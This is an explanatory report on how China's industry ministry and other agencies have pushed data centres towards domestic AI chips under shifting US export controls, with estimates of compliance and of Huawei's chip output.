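# China's industry ministry and domestic AI chips under US export controls

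## The ministry, the US controls and the chips they cover

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the country's telecoms and electronics industries and sets their industrial policy and standards. It is one of several Chinese bodies that have pressed data centres to buy AI chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Much of this pressure takes the form of window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions that officials give companies directly. The US controls are easier to follow because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces them, publishes its rules. BIS has changed the rules often, so the best chip that a Chinese company could legally buy has differed from year to year.

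### What MIIT controls, and what it does not

MIIT replaced the Ministry of Information Industry in 2008. It oversees telecoms operators, certifies their equipment, supervises product standards and approves fixed-asset investment in industry, communications and information technology. Institutes under the ministry, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, do much of the standards work. MIIT and the Ministry of Finance manage the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", through which the state buys stakes in chip companies. The fund's third phase, which began in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). MIIT therefore helps finance chip suppliers while regulating some of their largest potential customers, the state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

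Two other agencies hold powers that MIIT lacks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, approves and funds large projects. It can most easily set conditions on chips before a data centre is built, while the developer still needs permission or state money. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, can act against a particular foreign product on security grounds. In May 2023, after a security review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. The agencies' roles overlap (MIIT has some cybersecurity authority), and a report that "Chinese regulators" have told companies to avoid a chip could refer to any of the three.

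MIIT has recently been without a minister. A presidential order removed Li Lecheng on 6 November 2026 and named no successor (reproduced in 中国网, *中华人民共和国主席令（第九十一号）*, 2026). Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Party chiefs for provinces of Anhui, Henan, Fujian* (2026) had announced his move to Anhui some weeks earlier. The post was apparently still vacant on 27 November, when a vice minister, Ke Jixin, chaired a ministry-wide meeting, according to the ministry's notice (工业和信息化部, 2026).

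### Accelerators, memory, manufacturing and software

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are accelerators. In the Chinese policy debate, a domestic chip is an accelerator from a Chinese designer, even if some of its parts come from abroad.

Arithmetic is only useful if data arrives fast enough to keep the chip busy. High-bandwidth memory does this job: manufacturers stack several memory chips on top of one another and place the stack right beside the accelerator, with a very wide connection between the two. It matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip must read the model's stored parameters again for each new token (a word or piece of a word). Take a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H100 can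 read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it can go through the whole model at most 48 times a second, which caps the speed of a single reply at 48 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic is. (Operators get more total output by serving many users at once.)

A manufacturing node, such as "7 nanometres", is a generation of production technology. The number no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip, but a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. The most advanced nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML cannot sell to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, instead makes 7-nanometre-class chips on older machines by patterning the same layer several times. The extra steps raise costs and create more opportunities for defects.

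Defects determine yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a large accelerator of 8 square centimetres, a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre gives a yield of about 45%, and doubling the defect density cuts it to about 20%. Real yields are usually better, since designers include spare circuits and can sell a chip with some of its cores switched off. Still, yield falls as chip area grows, so a plant that gets good yields on small phone chips may get poor ones on large accelerators.

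The remaining obstacle for a buyer is software. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2007, and developers have been writing libraries and tools for it ever since. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to use Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Standard code may carry over with modest changes, but engineers must rewrite the routines they tuned by hand for Nvidia hardware, then check that the model still trains stably and gives the same results. The buyer pays for this work even if the new chip is as fast and as cheap as the old one, which helps explain why Chinese companies did not switch voluntarily.

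### How US rules measure a chip

US rules rank accelerators by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in the calculation. The US definition counts only dense arithmetic, which the H100 does at half that rate, about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score is the same. The H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and scores 2,368, below the main control threshold of 4,800.

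| Nvidia chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 4.0 |

Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing its combined TPP by that of one H100. By this measure, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. This is a fair guide to performance in training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, but it understates the H20's performance in generating text, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100. TPP also doesn't account for software or the speed of the links between chips.

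### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered only chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. China lost access to the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did AI calculations at essentially the same speed, and it could sell both legally for about a year. The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips, including logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and barred Americans from supporting such production without a licence. These manufacturing restrictions turned out to matter more for domestic chips, because they limit what Huawei's manufacturers can make.

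BIS closed the A800 and H800 loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It also added a lower tier of control, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance per square millimetre. The H20 was just under these limits. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence for controlled chips delivered anywhere in the world.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, restricting sales to China, including sales of memory from South Korean factories that use American technology. The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. The earlier rules on finished chips had, if anything, created demand for Huawei's products, but the memory restrictions applied to a component Huawei needed.

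In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped shipments. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

On 13 May 2025, between the block and its reversal, BIS warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that anyone using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked violating US export controls. US law covers some foreign-made goods if they were made with American software or equipment. BIS considered it highly probable that the Ascend chips met this description and that someone had needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, or the finished chips back to the designer. If nobody obtained one, General Prohibition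 10 bars anyone who knows about the violation from buying, using, financing or servicing the chips. Penalties can include imprisonment. BIS made an exception for obtaining a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

BIS phrased this as a warning about risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) interprets it more strongly, as effectively a prohibition that applies to people of any nationality, anywhere, and also covers comparable chips from other Chinese companies. A company can in principle rebut the presumption by showing that the licences exist, but Crowell & Moring expect this to be hard. Taken literally, the guidance means that a Chinese data centre following its own government's instructions is breaking US law. BIS has few ways to punish a company that operates only inside China, so the warning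 probably matters more to foreign customers for Ascend chips and to Chinese companies that could lose business abroad.

The largest loosening of the controls came in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips above the main threshold, but it began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to sales to American customers. President Trump had announced the change the month before, saying that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The change raised the TPP of the best chip that China could legally import from about 2,400 to about 15,800, although Beijing placed its own limits on purchases.

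These measures all restricted who could receive a chip, but a Chinese company could still rent one over the cloud. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud, a position it repeated in 2014. Further guidance in May 2025, summarised by Crowell & Moring, left ordinary commercial rental open but warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

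BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, largely closed the gap. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". BIS's announcement credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National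 Security Council, which is unusual because BIS normally drafts its own rules (BIS, 2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to both Wiley and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a cluster over linked sites. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which suggests companies may dispute any attempt to penalise past deals.

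The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

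Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about 5,000 H20s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours, so a company renting just under the new threshold could repeat it without a licence in about five months. Training runs that need tens of thousands of chips at once would require a licence.

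## What data centres have been told to buy, and how far they comply

China's published plans and lists on AI chips mostly set targets or offer support. Information about outright bans and case-by-case approvals comes from journalists, who usually cite unnamed officials or company employees. The table lists MIIT's measures first, then those of local governments, other national agencies and regulators that the journalists' sources did not identify.

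| Date | Issuing body | Who it binds | What it requires | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2023 | MIIT and five other agencies | Government planners | More than 300 exaflops of national computing power by 2025; no chip quota | Public |
| Sept 2024 | MIIT and other regulators | AI companies | Avoid the H20 and prefer domestic chips | Reported |
| Dec 2025 | MIIT | Ministries, state firms, public institutions | Buy from an approved list that now includes domestic AI chips | Reported |
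| Jan 2026 | MIIT and seven other agencies | Government planners | Support development of high-end training chips | Public |
| June 2026 | MIIT | Telecoms sector | 17 tasks on networks and AI | Public |
| Sept 2026 | MIIT | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | Report planned purchases of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 | Reported |
| Mar 2024 | Shanghai | New AI data centres in the city | More than 50% domestic chips by 2025 | Public |
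| Apr 2024 | Beijing city | Companies that want a subsidy | Buy domestic accelerators | Public |
| Nov 2025 | Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Data centres that want cheap power | Use domestic chips | Reported |
| July–Sept 2025 | CAC | Nvidia; large internet companies | Explain H20 security risks; stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Summons public, order reported |
| May 2026 | Two security evaluation agencies | State buyers, as a reference | Nine certified domestic AI chips | Public |
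| May 2026 | NDRC | Model developers | Adapt models to domestic chips | Public statement |
| June 2026 | NDRC | State telecoms carriers and their suppliers | At least 80% local core technology | Reported draft |
| 2026 | NDRC | Companies buying the H200 | Get approval for each purchase | Reported |
| Aug 2025 | Unidentified | Publicly owned data centres | More than 50% domestic chips | Reported |
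| Nov 2025 | Unidentified | New data centres with state funds | Use only domestic chips | Reported |
| Late 2025 | Unidentified | Buyers of scarce high-end chips | Accept official allocation | Reported |

### MIIT's plans, guidance and approved list

MIIT's published documents contain little about whose chips to buy. The October 2023 plan for computing infrastructure aimed to raise China's total computing power from about 197 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) to more than 300 by 2025, with AI computing making up 35% of it. The plan set no share for domestic chips, so in the short run it probably increased demand for Nvidia's.

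The ministry's January 2026 opinions on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, support work on high-end training chips, AI servers and high-speed connections. They focus more on helping suppliers than on restricting buyers. The June 2026 guidelines are mostly about networks. *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they call for faster links between computing hubs and for more than 75% coverage by 2028 of city networks that can reach computing power within a millisecond. The article doesn't mention a chip quota.

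In private, the ministry has apparently been more specific. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that several regulators, including MIIT, had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and encouraged them to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. This was window guidance, which companies could legally ignore. Bloomberg's sources said Beijing had avoided a ban because it did not want to handicap its own AI companies. Some firms were rushing to buy H20s before Washington could block the sales, while also buying Huawei chips to please officials.

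Nvidia's accounts suggest that the guidance had little effect. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, even though the US government stopped shipments before the quarter was over. Nobody knows what sales would have been without the guidance, but it did not stop the large buyers.

An approved list is harder to ignore because a state buyer can order a listed product without much explanation but must justify or abandon an order for anything else. Stratfor's *China* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in December 2025 that MIIT had added processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies to such a list. The list is part of Xinchuang, a long-running programme to replace foreign technology in the public sector. According to 3DTested's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*, it goes to ministries, state-owned companies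 and public institutions, but not to private companies such as ByteDance. The government has not released it. TrendForce, a market research firm also citing the Financial Times, wrote that several agencies and state firms had received the list and that it was their first formal written instruction.

### Local quotas and cheap electricity

In March 2024 Shanghai's communications administration, which is MIIT's local branch, and other city departments published a plan that set an explicit quota. Domestic chips were to make up more than half of the chips in new AI data centres by 2025. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing sources, reported that this had become a national requirement for publicly owned data centres.

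A quota's effect depends on what officials count. If a domestic chip has a third of an H100's total processing performance, a data centre with equal numbers of the two would be 50% domestic by chip count, but the domestic chips would supply only a quarter of its computing power.

Under an April 2024 plan, Beijing's city government instead offered to pay part of the cost when companies bought domestic accelerators. It aimed to make the city's AI computing infrastructure fully self-reliant by 2027.

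In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Large internet companies had complained that domestic chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same output. With the price halved, electricity for that output costs 65% (1.3 × 0.5) to 75% (1.5 × 0.5) of what an Nvidia user pays at full price.

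But the saving is small compared with the price of the hardware. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt all year, cooling included, uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 7,000 yuan, so halving the bill saves about 3,500 yuan (roughly $500) a year on a chip that can cost well over 100,000 yuan. The subsidy deals with the complaint about electricity but would not pay for much of the work of moving software to a new chip.

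### The CAC, the NDRC and the order on state-funded projects

Pressure on private buyers increased sharply in the summer of 2025, after the US government promised to license the H20 again. On 31 July the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, links the chip's cool reception in China to Chinese wariness of American control over the country's chip supply. In August several outlets reported that regulators were pressing companies to justify or suspend H20 orders. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

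This time Nvidia's H20 sales collapsed to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 1% of sales in the quarter to April. Besides Chinese pressure, the time Nvidia and the US government took to settle the terms of the licences may also have reduced sales. But Nvidia had licences by then, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and Chinese competition.

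The strictest measure came that autumn. Two people told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips (The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The threshold makes practical sense because redesigning is fairly cheap early on, before a developer has built the power supply, cooling and software around a particular chip.

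The order could affect much of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of it for AI data centres since 2021. One of the two sources said a private company's project in the northwest had stopped before breaking ground. Neither source identified the regulators who issued the order, and both were unsure whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

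Officials have also overseen the distribution of scarce high-end chips and favoured domestic ones such as Huawei's Ascend series, according to Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*, which is based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A company willing to buy domestic chips may still have to wait for its allocation, so a slow switch is not necessarily disobedience.

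State buyers have had a public list of certified domestic AI chips since May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reports that two evaluation agencies, neither part of MIIT, certified nine chips from seven makers as "secure and reliable". The chips include Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two from Alibaba, and the certificates last three years. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* describes the scheme as a reference standard for government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. All nine received Level I certification, and the agencies have announced no higher-level awards for AI chips.

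Cambricon is missing from the May list, although MIIT had reportedly approved its processors in December. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, is also missing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Manufacturers choose whether to submit their chips, so a missing company has not necessarily failed the evaluation.

The NDRC has meanwhile tried to make domestic chips easier to use. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, discussed AI at a press conference on 22 May 2026 (Xu, *NDRC*, 2026). Caixin's *Business Brief (May 25)* (2026) reported that the commission would guide Chinese developers to adapt their models to domestic chips. If a developer releases a model that already runs well on Ascend chips, data centres that use it have less conversion work to do. The policy statement set no deadline or penalty.

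A much larger NDRC plan was still a draft when Bloomberg reported it in June. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes government spending of about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, mostly run by China Mobile and China Telecom. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, which includes AI chips, so the domestic share of the chips alone could be lower. If officials measured the 80% by value, and accelerators made up 60% of the total value, a centre that bought everything else domestically could still buy a third of its accelerators abroad (20 ÷ 60).

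The NDRC has since publicly estimated a larger total, about 4 trillion yuan of new investment in the computing network during the current five-year plan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). The two totals may cover different investments, so the public figure doesn't confirm the draft's 80% requirement.

### H200 approvals and the reliability of the reports

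Reporting on the H200 is a good test of how far to trust unnamed sources. In January 2026, as the US government opened the way for sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the chip out. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved the purchase of several hundred thousand. Yet in May Kress said that the H200 had earned Nvidia no revenue in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Both January reports may have been accurate about what officials intended at the time, but four months later the reported approval had not led to sales.

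According to the same Straits Times article, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites a separate source for the plan to allow limited purchases, and adds that companies would have to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs.

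In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, but now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* points out that the city lacks the data centres, and possibly the electricity, to take so many. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the NDRC had to approve every purchase, and Nvidia held around 500,000 of the chips, largely for Chinese customers.

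The three August articles all repeat one Financial Times story, which had two sources, so they are not independent corroboration. The July reports are better evidence of a change in policy, because two news organisations had separate sources and deliveries came soon afterwards.

MIIT's role in the next round is less certain. In September, ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the ministry had asked companies to declare their planned purchases of the RTX PRO 5500, a chip for professional workstations, and had told some of them that the government intended to approve the orders. Reuters could not immediately verify this. An Nvidia spokesperson said on the record that China's "own limits on US imports" were restricting American firms, which supports the existence of Chinese controls but does not show who runs them.

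The evidence that Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips is strong, because named people at Nvidia have confirmed it and the company's sales are consistent with it. The evidence is weaker on details such as the issuing agency, the exact percentage and the regions covered. The 30% and 80% thresholds in particular could be wrong, or officials could have changed them since.

### What buyers actually did

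The most detailed check on compliance is a Reuters review published in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (November 2026). Reporters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects and equipment deals built around restricted Nvidia chips (the H100, H200 and H800) with a combined reported value of more than 23 billion yuan. The customers included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres, many of them the kinds of buyer the state-sector rules seem to target.

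The total combines planned investments, signed contracts and finished installations. It also includes buildings, power systems and other infrastructure, so spending on Nvidia chips must be lower. Some of the chips may never have arrived. Reuters could not tell whether the thousands of chips expected at a site in Gansu had been delivered. The documents also do not show how restricted hardware reached its users.

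The review also does not show the rate of compliance, because it did not compare these projects with all the data centres that chose domestic chips. The 23 billion yuan is a little over 3% of the $100 billion in state funding that Reuters had counted a year earlier, although the two figures cover different sets of projects. Public bodies may be overrepresented, since they publish tenders and private companies mostly do not. A project with Nvidia chips may not have broken any Chinese rule if it had no state funding, or if regulators let it continue because it was nearly finished.

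However, some public institutions were buying Nvidia chips long after the reported orders. Another Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), examined 26 records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting computing services that used them. One university bought two H200s in October, about ten months after MIIT's list reportedly went out. The amounts were small, and universities may have exemptions.

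Market data also show a partial switch. Nvidia still supplied an estimated 34% of AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the research firm IDC that Reuters cited in its November review. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had said the year before that its share had fallen from 95% to zero. Both figures could be roughly right, because Huang was talking about Nvidia's ability to sell directly in China, while IDC counted shipments. Chinese buyers as a group were still far from the 100% domestic purchasing that the reported order demands of state-funded projects.

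Before that order, Chinese firms aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in the western deserts, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Fortune (2025) cited in August 2025. The order may have stopped some of these installations.

The largest private companies are now moving further towards domestic chips, though not necessarily because Beijing told them to. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported in December that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic chips. It attributed the change to the November US rule on remote access, which threatens the overseas data centres where they rent Nvidia computing power. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, likewise describe US restrictions pushing Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers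 while Beijing presses for self-reliance. Because both governments' policies encourage domestic purchases, a rise in 2027 will not by itself show that companies are obeying Beijing.

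## Whether the policy works, and whether Chinese chips can meet demand

Chinese companies are buying more domestic chips, but people who follow the industry disagree about whether this helps China and which government is responsible. Much of the disagreement stems from factual disputes about whether Beijing would have pushed domestic chips without the US controls and how many useful chips Huawei and its suppliers can make.

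### Supporters, sceptics and the two sides of the US debate

The Chinese case for the policy is that foreign supply can stop at any time. In April 2025, the month Washington halted H20 shipments, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build AI hardware and software that it controls. In his Huawei speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025) said he expected mainland chipmakers to lag in process technology for a long time, so China could count only on computing power from production lines it had access to.

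Supporters add that revenue from guaranteed buyers pays for improvement. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the industry analyst Ma Jihua says customers would report faults in performance, compatibility and stability, and chipmakers would fix them. Revenue from inference (running finished models for users) would then help fund the development of training chips, which is harder. Ma conceded that this may not close China's computing gap overnight.

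*How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, which the consultancy Trivium China wrote just after the November 2025 order on state-funded data centres, describes Beijing as "tacitly promising a protected market" to Chinese chip designers. It adds that because officials never published the order, they can let some foreign chips back in if they have moved too early.

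*Domestic substitution in AI chips*, from the German China research institute MERICS, describes Chinese AI chips as "neither as good nor as plentiful" as Western ones. MERICS analyst Wendy Chang calls the policy "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete and that AI development won't suffer. If the bet fails, Chinese AI developers will be left with slower and scarcer hardware.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire defends the US export controls, arguing that Huawei's chips are too few and too weak to replace Nvidia's. He estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

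Nvidia led opposition to the controls under Jensen Huang, whose resignation as chief executive the company announced in November 2026. In an interview with the Associated Press, Huang blamed the controls for the loss of Nvidia's 95% share of the Chinese market, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*. Forkast reported that by May 2026 he was saying Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. In this view, the controls gave Huawei a protected market and the customers and engineers who had been improving Nvidia's products.

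Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest, has given the US government much higher estimates of Huawei's output than McGuire's. The Wire China points out that even these estimates leave Huawei far short of Nvidia.

### Would Beijing have done this without the controls?

China was subsidising chips long before October 2022. It set up the Big Fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019. But these programmes mostly funded suppliers and did little to influence the buyers of AI chips. Nvidia still had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

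The United States was already restricting Huawei before 2022. It put the company on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips, which ended production of the original Ascend 910. Some of the early enthusiasm for self-reliance was therefore a response to US restrictions.

The pressure on buyers came later, starting with Shanghai's quota and the window guidance against the H20 in 2024. Nvidia's share of the accelerators shipped in China fell to 55% in 2025, with Chinese makers at 41%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share fell further in the first half of 2026. This timing fits Huang's account, although market shares don't show how much of the change came from Washington's bans and how much from Beijing's orders.

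Beijing's behaviour when Washington loosened the rules is harder to explain with Huang's account. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that the change in US policy would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Beijing could have accepted this much better offer and let companies buy freely, but it let in few H200s.

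McGuire had called the earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still held back. That counts against his explanation, unless Chinese officials were waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Still, the refusal doesn't show that Beijing would have acted without the controls. By 2026 Washington had repeatedly blocked chips it had earlier allowed. Even a government with no prior interest in self-reliance might reasonably distrust the next offer.

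The controls most likely made the policy broader and faster. Xinchuang already covered products that American companies could sell to China without difficulty, so it would probably have reached AI chips in state data centres eventually. It's much less likely that officials would have questioned ByteDance and Alibaba about their Nvidia orders if Nvidia had remained a dependable supplier.

A Chinese planning document from before October 2022 that set a domestic share for AI accelerators would be strong evidence against Huang. Several years of guaranteed US supply would be a better test. Huang would look right if Beijing soon stopped restricting private buyers, but if the restrictions continued, the desire for self-reliance would be enough to explain the policy. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes this test unlikely any time soon.

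### How many chips Huawei makes

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output varied widely. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected memory to run short. Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units* reports that the bank Mizuho estimated more than 700,000. Mizuho came closest, as IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China that year, according to Wallstreetcn.

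The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate for 2026, which it built up from the memory available to Huawei.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Huawei chips | Computing power as share of Nvidia's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mizuho, in Wccftech | 2025 | Bank analysts' estimate | Over 700,000 in 2025 | Not given |
| IDC, in Wallstreetcn | 2026 | Count of shipments in China | 812,000 in 2025 | Not given |
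| McGuire, median case | Dec 2025 | High end of public output estimates, multiplied by chip specifications | 400,000 in 2025; 1 million in 2026; 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | Dec 2025 | Double the median output | 800,000 in 2025; 2 million in 2026; 4 million in 2027 | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Memory supply, source by source | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026 |
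| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 2026 | Same, without foreign or slower memory | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 | About 1% through 2028 |

Some sources give more precise figures for Huawei's output, 5.3% of Nvidia's for 2025 and 2.2% for 2027. The Wire China attributes the 5.3% to McGuire, and the 2.2% almost certainly comes from the same calculation, since it matches the 2% in his high case. McGuire intended that case to be generous to Huawei. For 2025 it was about right on the number of chips, but it assumed that all of them were 910Cs. Huawei also made many of the weaker 910B, so 5.3% is probably a little high. The 2027 figure depends on Huawei making four million chips, up from 1.5 million in 2026.

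Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of four groups:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful type of memory
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use leftover foreign memory, mostly stockpiled before the December 2024 controls
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

A 950 counts as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8. The total is around 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but only about 15% of the chip count depends on them.

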